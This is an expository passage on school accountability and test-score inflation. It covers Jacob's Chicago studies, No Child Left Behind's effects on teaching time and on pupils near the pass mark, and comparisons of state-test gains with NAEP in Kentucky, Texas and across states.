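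Jacob is cautious about calling the rest of the gap score inflation. In *High Stakes in Chicago*, his summary for general readers in Education Next, he explains that the Illinois test put more weight on problem-solving and often put computations in word problems. Its reading passages were longer, and a question could have several correct answers. Pupils may also have tried harder on the Iowa test once it mattered and less hard on the Illinois test once it didn't.

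The stakes of the Illinois test had changed as well. Before 1996 it was arguably the more important of the two tests, because local newspapers printed each school's results and, from 1995, the state used them to put weak schools on a watch list. Some of the earlier rise in Illinois scores may have come from preparation for that test. If so, the trend Jacob carried forward was too steep, and his method makes Illinois scores after 1996 look worse than it should. Over the whole decade, Chicago improved by roughly the same amount on both tests.

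### Which questions pupils got better at

The Iowa results for individual questions show more directly what pupils had learned. Chicago used the same version of the test in 1994, 1996 and 1998, so Jacob could compare success on identical questions before and after the reform, adjusting for their difficulty and position. The share of correct answers rose by 3.9 percentage points on basic mathematics (computation and number concepts) and by 1.7 points on more complex skills (estimation, data interpretation and word problems). His finer breakdown implies these changes:

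| Type of mathematics question | Change in correct answers, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Computing with fractions | +5.7 |
| Probability and statistics | +4.6 |
| Computing with whole numbers | +3.5 |
| Rounding | +3.3 |
| Reading amounts from a chart | +3.3 |
| Word problems with several steps | +1.2 |
| Interpreting relationships in a chart | +1.1 |
| Choosing a strategy for a word problem | +0.3 |
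| Estimation problems involving currency | −0.8 |

Most of the small differences are within the margin of error, and the last figure is not clearly below zero. The gap between basic and complex skills is much more certain. But two complex skills, rounding (part of estimation) and reading amounts from a chart (part of data interpretation), improved about as much as whole-number arithmetic. A teacher can teach rounding as a rule, but choosing a strategy is harder to teach that way.

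Measurability cannot explain this pattern, because every question was multiple choice, marked the same way and counted toward the same total. Jacob suggests that teachers concentrated on computation and number concepts because these made up a large part of the Iowa test and seemed easier to teach. Either reason would be enough to produce uneven progress among skills that were equally easy to measure.

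In Education Next, Jacob divides schools by their previous results and finds that the weakest, which were under the most pressure, improved in problem-solving and data analysis as well as in computation. The strongest schools made little or no progress on the harder skills. His figures show citywide gains in every area, from 4.3 points in problem-solving to 7.1 in number concepts.

In reading, by contrast, pupils improved about equally on questions about facts, inferences and an author's viewpoint, but much more on questions near the end of the test. Correct answers rose by 3.6 points in the first fifth of the test and by 6.7 points in the last fifth. Jacob attributes the difference to pupils who used to give up or fill in answers at random but now kept concentrating. Gains from such stamina are score inflation, but pupils who had learned to read faster would also do better at the end, and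 the data can't separate the two explanations.

Guessing contributed little to the gains in scores. The Iowa test had no penalty for wrong answers, but before the reform about 38% of pupils left at least one question blank in mathematics, and 20% did in reading. After the reform, pupils answered 1 to 1.5 percentage points more of the questions, while the share of their answers that were correct rose by 4 to 5 points. Even if pupils had guessed every additional answer at random, those guesses would account for only 10 to 15% of the gains.

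### Subjects that did not count

Chicago also gave Iowa tests in science and social studies in some grades, but attached no consequences to the results. Jacob compared scores in all four subjects in grades 4 and 8 between the last cohort before the reform and one from a year or two later.

| Subject | Change after the reform, all pupils | Change for the lowest-scoring pupils in the weakest schools |
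|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.23 | 0.26 |
| Reading | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| Science | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| Social studies | 0.05 | 0.01 |

The changes are in standard deviations. The right-hand column shows the sum of Jacob's separate estimates for pupils in the bottom tenth nationally and for schools where fewer than 20% of pupils had reached national norms.

Science and social studies scores rose, but more slowly than reading and mathematics scores, so the neglect was relative. Jacob's abstract describes teachers as "substituting away from" science and social studies, which could easily suggest that scores fell. He had too few years of data to estimate a trend in these subjects, so it remains unknown whether scores would have risen faster without the reform. The National Academy of Sciences sees no sign of a trade-off in the published results, because the change was positive.

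The right-hand column makes some shift of effort more plausible. The lowest-scoring pupils gained a lot in the subjects they had to pass and almost nothing in the others, while stronger pupils gained in all four. If the reform had simply made everyone work harder, or had improved science through better reading, as seems to have happened in India, the lowest-scoring pupils should have gained in science too.

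Teachers' and principals' accounts are consistent with a partial shift. In *Teachers and Students Speak*, published in Education Next, Robin Tepper Jacob and Susan Stone report that about 40% of the teachers and principals surveyed said they spent less time on science and social studies because of the promotion policy, while 57% said they did not.

Science was tested but carried no stakes, so a lack of measurement cannot explain its slower progress. Mathematics also counted for neither promotion nor probation in grades 4, 5 and 7. Its scores in those grades still rose by 0.13 standard deviations in 1997, about as much as scores in reading, which did count for probation. But some of these pupils wrongly believed that the promotion rule applied to them, and all of them would face it within two years, so their teachers had good reason to teach mathematics anyway.

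### Keeping pupils out of the results

A school could also raise its results by placing low-scoring pupils in special education, because Chicago exempted many special education pupils from the test or left their scores out of the official figures. Jacob estimates that by 1998 the reform had increased the share of pupils in special education by 1 to 3 percentage points, a relative rise of 14 to 24%. Among sixth graders who scored in the bottom quarter nationally, placements rose by about 50% in the weakest schools, which were most at risk of probation, and by 32% in the middle group, with no increase in the strongest schools.

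But these exclusions explain very little of the test gains. Jacob repeated his eighth-grade analysis for 1998 with the unreported scores included, and the effect in mathematics stayed at 0.30. He then assigned every untested pupil a score at the 10th percentile of their school and year, and found an effect of 0.32.

More children also repeated grades that had no promotion test. In 1997 the share rose by a third in first grade, doubled in second grade, and increased by 150 to 200% in grades 4, 5 and 7. Few children had repeated these grades before, so the increases amounted to about 1.5 to 2.5 extra pupils per hundred. Jacob attributes this to teachers giving weak pupils an extra year before they took the test. Teachers may also have taken the end of social promotion as a general instruction to be stricter.

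Nagaoka and Roderick (2004) found that Chicago pupils who were held back had generally not benefited. Jacob and Lefgren found that repeating a grade made older pupils modestly more likely to drop out of school, with no significant effect on younger ones. Jacob's estimates of the test gains cannot reflect the effects of repeating a grade, because they cover only pupils in a grade for the first time.

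### How much the tested skills are worth

Jacob concludes that judging the reform "depends largely on how one values these skills", and on how far one believes that other, untested skills declined. In Education Next he argues that a gain on a test can matter even if it doesn't reflect mastery of the whole subject. A child who has learned to add fractions has learned something useful, even if the improvement doesn't appear on a different exam. He would not count gains from cheating or better testing conditions, and he has doubts about counting gains from extra concentration on test day. By this standard, much of the improvement in mathematics was real, though narrower than the total score suggested. The improvement in reading is harder to judge, because stamina may account for part of it.

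The other half of his condition concerns skills that neither test covered, and the evidence on those is thin. In the Education Next surveys, teachers reported spending about 10.5 hours a year on practice tests and test-taking strategies in 1994, and 21 hours in 1999. In the weakest schools, the time rose from 14 hours to 32. These figures probably understate the change, because half of the 43 teachers whom researchers interviewed had matched their curriculum to the test, but only 4% regarded curriculum content as test preparation. Not all of the matching was narrow, since eighth-grade teachers moved from the simplest arithmetic towards material suited to the grade.

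Language arts teachers spent a larger share of their time on reading and a smaller share on public speaking, listening and handwriting. These skills are much harder to check than science, and the shift is the most direct sign in Chicago that teachers moved away from objectives that are hard to check. The surveys don't show whether pupils became worse speakers or listeners.

Teachers' support for struggling pupils, which was not tested, also seems to have improved. In 1994 the lowest-scoring pupils in grades 6 and 8 reported much less personal support from their teachers than other pupils did, and by 2001 most of that gap had closed. Only about half of the pupils in these grades answered the survey, and the city had also expanded its after-school programmes, so the promotion rule may not be the cause. The rule may still have contributed, because helping struggling pupils was one way to get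 them past the test.

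## Teaching time and pupil attention under No Child Left Behind

The No Child Left Behind Act extended school accountability to every American state in 2002. It judged schools almost entirely on reading and mathematics, which gave teachers a reason to spend less time on everything else. Researchers can estimate what the law changed by comparing states that already had similar systems with states that had none.

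### What the law counted

Each state had to test pupils in reading and mathematics, choose a pass mark, and report the share of pupils in every school who reached it. States set rising targets for this share, which had to reach 100% by 2013–14. A school that met its target had made "adequate yearly progress". Riddle (2007), in *Adequate Yearly Progress (AYP)*, explains that meeting the target depended mainly on the combined scores of groups of pupils. A school could therefore miss its target because of the results of one ethnic group, poorer pupils or pupils in special education. If it kept missing the target, it had to let pupils transfer to other public schools and offer extra help to those who stayed. Eventually the state could replace its staff.

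Judson (2013), in *The Relationship Between Time Allocated for Science in Elementary Schools*, sets out how the testing requirements came into force.

| Subject | Tests the law required | Consequences for schools |
|---|---|---|
| Reading and mathematics | At first once each in grades 3–5, 6–9 and 10–12; every year in grades 3–8 from 2005–06 | Yes |
| Science | Once each in grades 3–5, 6–9 and 10–12 from 2007–08 | Only if the state chose |
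| History and the arts | None | None required |

Science helps to separate the effect of testing a subject from the effect of attaching stakes to the results. From 2007–08 every state had to test science, but only 11 states used the results to reward or punish schools.

### How teaching time changed

The usual complaint about the law was curriculum narrowing, a shift of teaching time from untested subjects and skills to tested ones. The most widely quoted figures come from the Center on Education Policy's *Instructional Time in Elementary Schools* (2008). In its survey, officials in 349 school districts reported in the winter of 2006–07 how weekly teaching time in elementary schools had changed since 2001–02.

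| Subject | Districts reporting a change | Average change in those districts, minutes | Implied average for all districts, minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 58% | +141 | +82 |
| Mathematics | 45% | +89 | +40 |
| Social studies | 36% | −76 | −27 |
| Science | 28% | −75 | −21 |
| Recess | 20% | −50 | −10 |
| Art and music | 16% | −57 | −9 |
| Physical education | 9% | −40 | −4 |

The last column multiplies the two before it, assuming nothing changed in the other districts. It shows why the 75-minute cut in science can mislead. Districts that made such cuts reduced science time by a third, but most districts reported no cut.

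These figures are officials' recollections of a five-year change, and the implied additions of about 122 minutes a week exceed the cuts of about 71. Some districts may have lengthened the school day or taken time from activities that weren't on the list, but officials may also have overestimated how much time they had added for reading and mathematics.

Teachers' own reports avoid the problem of memory, because a national survey asked them at intervals how many hours they were currently teaching each subject. Morton and Dalton (2007), in *Changes in Instructional Hours in Four Subjects by Public School Teachers*, give these weekly averages for grades 1 to 4:

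| Subject | 1987–88 | 1993–94 | 1999–2000 | 2003–04 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 11.0 | 10.9 | 10.9 | 11.6 |
| Mathematics | 4.9 | 5.3 | 5.7 | 5.4 |
| Social studies | 2.8 | 3.0 | 2.9 | 2.5 |
| Science | 2.6 | 3.0 | 2.6 | 2.3 |

Between the last two surveys, social studies lost about 24 minutes a week and science about 18. But mathematics also lost 18 minutes, although it counted as much as reading under the law. Science had already lost 24 minutes between 1993–94 and 1999–2000, before the law existed. Some states had introduced their own accountability systems by then, so this earlier fall may have a similar cause. Morton and Dalton describe the trend but do not claim to explain it.

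The best evidence about cause comes from Dee, Jacob and Schwartz (2013), in *The Effects of NCLB on School Resources and Practices*. They reasoned that the law should have changed little in states that already had similar accountability and much more in the others. Using the same teacher survey, extended to 2007–08, they estimated

effect of the law = departure from trend in states new to accountability − departure from trend in states that already had it.

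As in the comparison of Chicago with other cities, changes common to both groups cancel out. The researchers refined the comparison by counting the years each state had gone without accountability.

By 2007–08, No Child Left Behind had raised the share of core teaching time (English, mathematics, science and social studies) that went to English and mathematics by 3.6 percentage points, from about 74%. Social studies lost 1.9 points and science 1.7, roughly a seventh of each subject's time, although the estimate for science is only weakly significant. Total core time didn't detectably change, so teachers had moved time from one subject to another. In a typical core week of 21.8 hours, this was about 47 more minutes of English and mathematics, 25 fewer of social studies and 22 fewer of science.

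The cuts are close to the averages implied by the officials' survey, but the gain for English and mathematics is less than half as large. The two studies measure slightly different things, since Dee and colleagues estimate only what the law added in states without earlier accountability.

The method estimates earlier trends from very little data, because the survey ran only twice between 1993 and the start of the law. A simpler comparison that ignores those trends gives a similar answer, 3.0 points instead of 3.6. The researchers also tested household income, which the law could hardly have affected so quickly, and found an apparent effect in the survey years. This suggests that the two groups of states were changing in other ways too, but adjusting for income left the main results on teaching time much the same.

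### Where science counted

Judson compared fourth-grade teachers in the five states whose accountability rules had to include fourth-grade science with those in states that gave science no weight. In 2009, 35.4% of teachers in the first group said they taught science for at least four hours a week, compared with 15.7% in the second. Both groups spent about the same amount of time on reading and mathematics.

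Every state had to test science by then, so the difference can't be due to some states having a test and others not. It fits the idea that schools spend more time on subjects with higher stakes. But states chose whether to count science, and those that valued it may have both counted it and taught more of it. Judson had no state figures from before the law to check this.

Between 2005 and 2009, the share of teachers who spent four hours or more on science rose from 12.2% to 15.7% in the states that gave the subject no weight, and from 30.6% to 35.4% in the five states where it counted. Many states in the first group were introducing science tests in those years. If testing alone attracted teaching time, that group should have had the larger increase, but its increase was slightly smaller, so the new tests probably had little to do with the rise there.

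### Teaching time under the successor law

The Every Student Succeeds Act replaced No Child Left Behind in 2015. It dropped the 100% target and gave states more freedom in how they judged schools, but it kept the reading and mathematics tests. There is much less evidence on teaching time since then. In December 2025 the Lawrence Hall of Science, a science centre at the University of California, Berkeley, published *Reclaiming Time for Elementary Science to Elevate Achievement Across Subjects*. It treats school leaders as the key to more consistent science teaching because they draw up the timetable. Science educators evidently still think their subject is short of time, but they might think so under any law, and their appeal can't be used to work out how many minutes schools have cut or restored.

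The cuts may also have done little for reading. Education Week's *Social Studies and Science Get Short Shrift in Elementary Schools* (2024) describes a 2020 study by the Fordham Institute, an education think tank. Pupils who had an extra 30 minutes of social studies a day in grades 1 to 5 did better on fifth-grade English tests than pupils who had less, after controlling for kindergarten reading ability and family background. The study did not assign the extra lessons at random, but if the effect is real, social studies and reading are partly complements, and a school that cuts one to make room for the other gains less than it expects.

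### Did pupils learn less of the subjects that did not count?

Cutting a subject's teaching time by a seventh doesn't necessarily mean pupils learn a seventh less. Dee and colleagues found that most of the extra time went to reading, yet earlier research on the law's effects had found gains in mathematics and none in reading. Policy Analysis for California Education, a research centre, summarizes a 2013 study by Rolf Blank in which more time on science was associated with higher science scores, but pupils' social background mattered more.

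The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a federal test given to a national sample of pupils, can serve as an audit measure because it has no consequences for their schools. Judson (2012), in *When Science Counts as Much as Reading and Mathematics*, used it to compare science results in states that did and did not count the subject. In states that counted fourth-grade science, the average score rose from 147.8 in 2000 to 152.0 in 2009, compared with a rise from 149.4 to 149.9 in the other states. After adjusting for the 2000 scores, Judson found that the states that counted science led by 3.6 points, and they did no worse in reading or mathematics.

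This suggests that the other states neglected science by comparison. It can't show whether their pupils knew less science than before, because NAEP had changed what its science test covered. As with teaching time, only five states counted fourth-grade science, and they may have differed from the rest in other ways.

In eighth grade, counting science made no clear difference. Judson suggests this is because eighth-graders usually have a separate science teacher and fixed science lessons, whereas a fourth-grade teacher often covers every subject and can decide how to divide the day. If so, stakes shift effort only where people are free to reallocate it. Judson raises the possibility that fourth-grade teachers in the five states took the extra science time from art or physical education.

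In *Under Pressure*, Reback, Rockoff and Schwartz compared very similar schools that faced different risks of missing their targets because their states had different rules. Pressure had positive or neutral effects on achievement in reading, mathematics and science, and on how much pupils enjoyed learning. That counts against the view that threatened schools sacrificed science. But Dee and colleagues point out that such comparisons can miss part of the law's effect, because all the schools compared were subject to it.

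No Child Left Behind did not require a history test, but history scores rose in the lower grades. According to The Nation's Report Card, the average NAEP score in US history rose from 208 in 2001 to 214 in 2010 for fourth-graders, and from 260 to 266 for eighth-graders. The twelfth-grade average did not change significantly (287 in 2001 and 288 in 2010). The National Center for Education Statistics reports that over the longer period from 1994 to 2010, the lowest-scoring fourth-graders improved most, with a gain of 22 points at the 10th percentile.

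Civics results were more mixed. PR Newswire's *Fourth Graders Post Gains in Civics Knowledge and Skills Since 1998* reports that fourth-graders had their best result since 1998, eighth-graders showed no significant change, and twelfth-graders did worse in 2010 than in 2006. The twelfth-grade decline is absolute, and most of those pupils had been under the law since about fifth grade. But the fourth-graders improved after spending their whole school careers under it.

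These national averages make it unlikely that the law caused a general collapse in history or civics. They can't rule out relative neglect, because nobody knows how much scores would have risen without the law. The law may also have helped untested subjects, since Dee and colleagues estimate that it raised spending by about $570 per pupil, largely through state and local funding.

The evidence on the arts covers teaching time rather than pupils' skills. Dee and colleagues cite a government survey in which 90% of elementary teachers reported no change in time for arts education between 2004–05 and 2006–07. Teachers in schools that had missed their targets were more likely to report a cut. The survey would not capture any cuts schools made in the law's first two years.

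Dee and colleagues also examined how far teachers saw lateness, absence and apathy as problems in their schools, which no pupil test covered. Their main method shows an improvement of 0.22 standard deviations, and the simpler comparison shows almost none.

### Pupils near the pass mark

The law also gave schools a reason to concentrate on certain pupils. Suppose the pass mark is 60, and a pupil's score varies by luck on the day with a standard deviation of 5 points. A teacher has enough spare time to raise one pupil's expected score by 5 points. The table shows how much this help would raise each pupil's chance of passing.

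| Expected score without help | Chance of passing, before and after help | Gain in percentage points | Gain if the pass mark were 70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0% and 0.1% | 0.1 | 0 |
| 55 | 16% and 50% | 34 | 2 |
| 75 | 99.9% and 100% | 0.1 | 14 |

All three pupils would learn the same amount from the help, but a school that wants more passes should give it to the pupil at 55. If the state raises the pass mark to 70, the pupil at 75 becomes the best choice, and helping the pupil at 55, like helping the one at 40, would do little to increase passes. A school judged on its average score would have no reason to favour one over another.

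Neal and Schanzenbach (2007), in *Left Behind by Design*, generalize this argument and conclude that higher standards can leave more weak pupils without extra help. They argue that the 100% target, which required every pupil to pass eventually, may not prevent this, because a school could expect many of its current weak pupils to leave before the deadline.

They tested the argument in Chicago, where the Illinois state test carried few consequences from 1999 to 2001 and became the official test under the law in 2002. They used the scores of pupils who took it in third grade in 1999 and fifth grade in 2001 to predict fifth-grade scores from third-grade scores. They then divided the fifth-graders of 2002 into ten equal groups by third-grade score and compared each group's fifth-grade scores with the predictions.

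The two weakest groups, whose pupils had less than a 10% chance of reaching either pass mark, did not improve. The weakest group scored about 0.04 standard deviations below the prediction in mathematics, a small but statistically significant loss. The third to ninth groups all gained, and the sixth gained most, by just under 0.1 standard deviations in reading and more than 0.13 in mathematics. The evidence for the strongest group was mixed.

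Neal and Schanzenbach found no similar pattern between 2004 and 2005, when the rules stayed broadly the same. But they found one among fifth-graders after Chicago's 1996 reform, which also judged schools by how many pupils scored above a set mark.

Sixth-graders in 1998, unlike fifth-graders, had to reach a second, much lower mark to avoid summer school. Even the weakest tenth had nearly a 20% chance of reaching this mark in reading or mathematics. Sixth-graders gained more than fifth-graders at every level, with some evidence of gains even in the weakest group. The third and fourth groups made about two months of extra progress. The threat of summer school gave these pupils their own reason to work harder, so their teachers' attention may explain only part of the difference.

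Neal and Schanzenbach had no direct record of how teachers divided their time. Schools might instead have chosen lessons that suited pupils in the middle and left the weakest behind. But Neal and Schanzenbach quote a first-hand account of deliberate selection from a staff member at a Maryland school: "We were told to cross off the kids who would never pass." The staff also crossed off pupils who were already certain to pass, and concentrated on the rest. A case study of a Texas school describes teachers using earlier results to sort pupils in much the same way.

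Measurability can't easily explain this pattern. The pupils in each year group took tests in the same subjects, and a computer could score a weak pupil's answers as easily as anyone else's. But schools gained more from improving some pupils' scores than others'. A test may be somewhat less precise for very weak pupils, but the sixth-graders' results suggest that having a mark within reach mattered more. Within a single tested subject, effort depended on how the rules turned scores into rewards and penalties.

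The weakest pupils did not lose out everywhere. Dee and colleagues report that the law raised fourth-grade NAEP mathematics scores nationwide for both low- and high-performing pupils. Judson describes studies in which schools under pressure helped pupils near the passing mark without holding back the strongest. Some states changed the rule to give schools partial credit for pupils who passed a lower mark, which gave schools a reason to help pupils who were still far from proficient.

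## State test gains compared with a national test without stakes

No Child Left Behind judged schools by their pupils' scores on state tests. If rising scores reflected real learning, pupils should also have improved on an audit measure, such as the Illinois test that Jacob used in Chicago.

For whole states, researchers usually use NAEP as the comparison. Klein, Hamilton and colleagues (2000) explain why it suits this purpose in *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?*. NAEP gives no results for individual pupils or schools, so a teacher gains nothing by preparing a class for it. Trained outsiders administer it. Each pupil answers only a sample of the questions, so the whole test can cover far more of the subject than one pupil could in a sitting.

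### How a score can rise faster than learning

Suppose a year of mathematics consists of 200 skills, and the state test's 40 questions cover the same 40 skills every year. A pupil starts out knowing half the skills, 20 of the 40 on the test and 80 of the other 160. The teacher has time to teach 20 more. The audit test draws its questions at random from all 200 skills, so the pupil's expected score on it equals the share of the subject they have mastered.

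| What happens | State test | Audit test |
|---|---|---|
| Before any extra teaching | 50% | 50% |
| The pupil learns 20 new skills, spread evenly | 60% | 60% |
| The pupil learns 20 new skills, all on the state test | 100% | 60% |
| The same, but the pupil also forgets 20 skills that are not on it | 100% | 50% |

In the third row, the pupil has learned as much as in the second, but the state score has risen by 50 points instead of 10. The extra 40 points are inflation, even though every answer is honest and the pupil has mastered every skill on the test. In the fourth row, the pupil knows no more of the subject than at the start.

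All 200 skills in this example are equally easy to mark, but the teacher favours 40 of them because she can predict that they will count. If the state drew a fresh 40 at random each year, she could raise the expected score only by teaching her pupils more of the subject. Daniel Koretz, a testing researcher at Harvard, argues more generally in Education Week (2008) that teachers can inflate scores only if they know something about this year's test, and that they usually know enough about its content, format, style or scoring to do so. He warns that aligning lessons closely with a state's published standards can make inflation worse, because teachers then concentrate on the way those standards present a skill.

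### Kentucky

In the 1990s Kentucky tried to avoid the problem with a better test. The Kentucky Instructional Results Information System, or KIRIS, relied partly on performance tasks rather than only on multiple-choice questions. According to Education Week (1998), teachers across the state could earn bonuses totaling millions of dollars if results improved, and schools that fell short could face outside intervention.

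In *The Validity of Gains in Scores on the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS)*, Koretz and Barron (1998) examined whether the quick rise in scores on Kentucky's state test meant that pupils had learned more. Kentucky is a good case to check because KIRIS was supposed to cover much the same skills as NAEP, so scores on the two tests should have moved roughly together. Cech (2008) reports in *Testing Expert Sees 'Illusions of Progress' Under NCLB* that between 1992 and 1994, fourth-grade reading scores rose sharply on KIRIS but slipped slightly on NAEP. NAEP tests only a sample of pupils, so it could miss a small improvement, but probably not a sharp one.

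*Perceived Effects of the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS)* (Koretz, Barron and colleagues, 1996) found that Kentucky teachers had made broad changes to their teaching and had also drilled students for the test. But the teachers credited the first rise in their own schools' scores much more to test preparation and familiarity with the test than to better knowledge or skills.

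Kentucky's NAEP results did improve later, with the average fourth-grade reading score rising from 211.6 in 1994 to 217.5 in 1998. The share of pupils excluded from the test also grew, from 3.9% to 8.9%, which alone could have raised the average. *Ky.'s 1998 NAEP Gains Declared Statistically Significant* (Hoff, 1999) reports that the gain remained when the researcher Lauress Wise took into account the excluded pupils' KIRIS results. But reading scores also rose nationally over the same four years, and we can't tell how much of Kentucky's improvement came from its accountability system.

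### Texas

Texas had the most celebrated gains of the decade. Pupils had to pass the Texas Assessment of Academic Skills (TAAS) to graduate from high school, and the results affected teachers' and principals' evaluations and sometimes their pay. Scores rose so fast, especially among Black and Hispanic pupils, that people spoke of a "Texas miracle".

Klein and colleagues compared gains on the TAAS, the Texas state test, with gains on NAEP, a national test without stakes. Between 1994 and 1998, white fourth-graders in Texas gained 0.31 standard deviations in reading on the TAAS and 0.13 on NAEP. Black and Hispanic pupils gained more on the TAAS, up to 0.49, but pupils of colour together gained only 0.15 on NAEP. Texas improved about as much on NAEP as the country did.

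In fourth-grade mathematics, however, NAEP scores in Texas rose by 0.25 to 0.43 standard deviations from 1992 to 1996, depending on the group, well above the national improvement. The TAAS gains were much larger still, although they covered slightly different years (1994 to 1998). In eighth-grade mathematics, Texas did only slightly better than the nation on NAEP, while its TAAS gains were very large. Texas pupils had therefore made real progress, but it was remarkable only in fourth-grade mathematics, and TAAS exaggerated it in all three comparisons.

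The gap between white and Black pupils also differed between the two tests. In 1998 the average white fourth-grader in Texas scored a full standard deviation above the average Black fourth-grader in reading on NAEP, and the gap had grown slightly since 1994. On the TAAS the gap was about half as large and shrinking fast. A ceiling effect may explain part of this difference, because some pupils answered nearly every TAAS question correctly and the test could not measure how far ahead they were. But a ceiling would also have held down the TAAS gains, so it can't explain why they were so much larger than NAEP's.

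Klein and colleagues had become suspicious because of a smaller study, in which about 2,000 fifth-graders at 20 Texas schools took three other tests a few weeks after the TAAS. Schools that did well on one of the three usually did well on the others, with correlations between 0.71 and 0.88. But a school's average on the TAAS mathematics test had almost no relation to its average on the other mathematics test (0.02). Individual pupils' scores on these two tests correlated at 0.46, and averaging over a school normally makes such a correlation stronger, because pupils' good and bad days cancel out. Perhaps some schools prepared harder for the TAAS than others, and this hid the differences in what their pupils knew. The researchers drew no firm conclusions, because they had studied only 20 schools in one part of the state and had not chosen them to be representative.

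### Comparisons across more states

Kentucky and Texas attracted attention because their gains were so large, so we can't infer from them what is typical. In *Test-Based Accountability and Student Achievement*, Jacob (2007) compared trends on state tests and NAEP in several states with quite different testing systems and found considerable inflation. In four states in the 1990s, state scores rose faster than NAEP scores by an average of 0.08 standard deviations every two years. Andrew Ho, a testing researcher, found the same average gap across 26 states between 2003 and 2005.

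Newspapers more often compare the shares of pupils who pass. Education Week (2007) describes a study of 12 states that compared each state's pass rate with the share of its pupils who were proficient on NAEP. From 2002 to 2006, the gap in reading grew or stayed the same in all but two states, and the gap in mathematics grew in eight.

Comparing pass rates can be misleading here, because NAEP's mark for proficiency is usually harder to reach than a state's passing mark. Suppose half the pupils pass the state test but only 16% are proficient on NAEP, and every pupil's real achievement improves by 0.1 standard deviations. The state's pass rate rises by 4.0 percentage points and NAEP's by 2.5, because more pupils are close to the state's mark. The gap between the two rates widens by 1.5 points even though no scores are inflated. Klein, Jacob and Ho avoided this problem by comparing scores in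 standard deviations.

### The current estimate

*Two Watches* (Reardon, Ho and Min, 2026) is the most complete comparison so far. It matches two-year changes on state tests with those on NAEP between 2009 and 2024, for reading and mathematics in grades 4 and 8. It excludes the pandemic years from 2019 to 2022 and any pair of years in which a state changed its test or pass marks, which leaves 628 matched changes.

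State scores rose faster than NAEP scores by an average of 0.051 standard deviations every two years, or by 0.047 if we count only the years since 2015. A gain of 0.05 would move an average pupil from the 50th to the 52nd percentile. If it continued for ten years on an unchanged test, it would add up to a quarter of a standard deviation. The difference since 2015 is also large enough to change the direction of the trend, with NAEP scores falling by an average of 0.018 standard deviations every two years and state scores rising by 0.029.

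The researchers had to allow for error in both tests. Their model treats each observed change as a sum:

observed change = average change across states + the state's true departure from that average + error.

They fitted this to both tests at once. The difference between the two averages is the 0.05 gap. The model also gives the reliability of each trend, which is the share of the variation between states that is real:

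reliability = variance of true changes / (variance of true changes + variance of errors).

Since 2015, only 0.45 of the variance in states' measured two-year NAEP gains has reflected true differences between states. States' true changes differ with a standard deviation of about 0.04, while the typical measurement error is 0.047, because NAEP usually tests only about 1,750 pupils per state in each subject and grade. If a state's NAEP gain is 0.10 above average, the best guess from NAEP alone is that its true gain was about 0.045 above average. A modest mismatch between the two tests in one state over two years is therefore weak evidence of inflation. The average gap over hundreds of comparisons is much more reliable, since random errors largely cancel out.

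### Why the paper gives several correlations

The model also estimates the correlation between the true changes on the two tests. In the May 2026 version of the paper, Reardon and colleagues give this correlation as 0.47 since 2009 and 0.61 since 2015, but elsewhere as between 0.6 and 0.9. The figures are based on different assumptions about error in the state tests.

States test nearly every pupil, so chance in who gets tested hardly affects the average. But they use new questions each year, and repeat a small number of old ones to put the new scores on the old scale. If pupils happen to find the repeated questions unusually easy one year, the state's average shifts, however many pupils take the test. The researchers calculated the 0.47 and 0.61 assuming that this "linking error" is zero. When they added a plausible amount, the 0.61 rose to as much as 0.87, which they rounded to get the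 top of their range. The correlation rises because the added error accounts for some of the disagreement between the tests.

The August version changes these figures to 0.45 and 0.58 with no linking error, and to a narrower range of 0.74 to 0.83 with a realistic amount. The table shows that version's results since 2015.

| Variance of linking error | Reliability of state trends | Correlation with NAEP | Average gap |
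|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.047 |
| 0.003 | 0.61 | 0.74 | 0.047 |
| 0.004 | 0.49 | 0.83 | 0.047 |

States don't publish their linking error, so Reardon and colleagues estimated it by comparing score changes across grades. On NAEP, scores in different grades tend to change by similar amounts within the same state and subject. The changes differ much more on state tests, and the researchers attribute the excess to linking error. Their estimate agrees with an earlier one from a single state's test. But if schools prepare pupils for the test more intensively in some grades than in others, that would also make the changes differ, and the true correlation would then be lower than 0.74 to 0.83.

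A high correlation means that states with larger gains on their own tests usually made larger gains on NAEP too, so state scores do carry information about learning. But it doesn't rule out inflation, because the correlation could be perfect even if every state's score were inflated by the same amount.

### Different content

State test scores may also have risen faster because pupils learned more of what their state had asked schools to teach. Each state writes its test to match its own standards, while NAEP follows a framework agreed by a national panel. If a state moves fractions from fifth grade to fourth, its fourth-graders may improve a great deal on the state test and only a little on NAEP, without any score inflation. Reardon and colleagues say the gap they found is consistent with both explanations, and they don't try to estimate how much each contributes.

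Jacob used Texas results on individual questions to test whether differences between the TAAS and NAEP explained the faster gains on the TAAS. Some obvious differences, such as NAEP's open-ended questions and its use of calculators and rulers, did not. Broader differences in skills and formats explained the gap for fourth-graders but not for eighth-graders. Even where content explains the gap, the gain may be narrow. If Texas pupils improved mainly on the skills and formats that the TAAS favoured, a parent who took the score as a measure of "mathematics" would have been misled. Klein and colleagues doubt that reading and mathematics in Texas could be so different from the same subjects elsewhere.

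As in Chicago, pupils may also have tried harder on the test that counted. Klein and colleagues argue that low effort on NAEP should stay fairly constant and so shouldn't affect the trend in its scores. This seems reasonable for NAEP, but effort on a state test could grow as its stakes increase, which would raise scores without any extra learning.

### Lax security

Phelps (2010), in *The Source of Lake Wobegon [updated]*, accepts that scores can be inflated but denies that high stakes are the cause. He revisits a 1987 survey by John Cannell, a West Virginia physician. Cannell was puzzled that pupils in his state scored above the national average on a commercial test, since the state did badly on other measures. He found that elementary pupils in every state scored above the national average. The finding became known as the Lake Wobegon effect, after a fictional town where all the children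 are above average.

School districts bought these tests from publishers and ran them without outside supervision. Staff could read the questions beforehand, allow extra time, reuse the same version for years and mark the answers themselves. By Phelps's count, only one of the tests carried legal consequences for pupils, teachers or schools. Score inflation was worst in states with a history of low achievement, whether or not they had a high-stakes testing programme. He concludes that lax security, including outright cheating, caused the inflation.

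Part of the dispute is over what "high-stakes" means. Researchers whom Phelps criticizes called a test high-stakes if newspapers ranked schools by its results, which made nearly every state's tests high-stakes. Phelps reserves the term for tests with consequences written into law or regulations. He is right that the broad definition leaves almost no low-stakes state tests for comparison. But he also says that administrators used the inflated scores to advertise their success, so they had an incentive to raise them even without a law. Cannell's data are good evidence that inflation doesn't require formal penalties, but they don't show that it would occur if nobody cared about the results.

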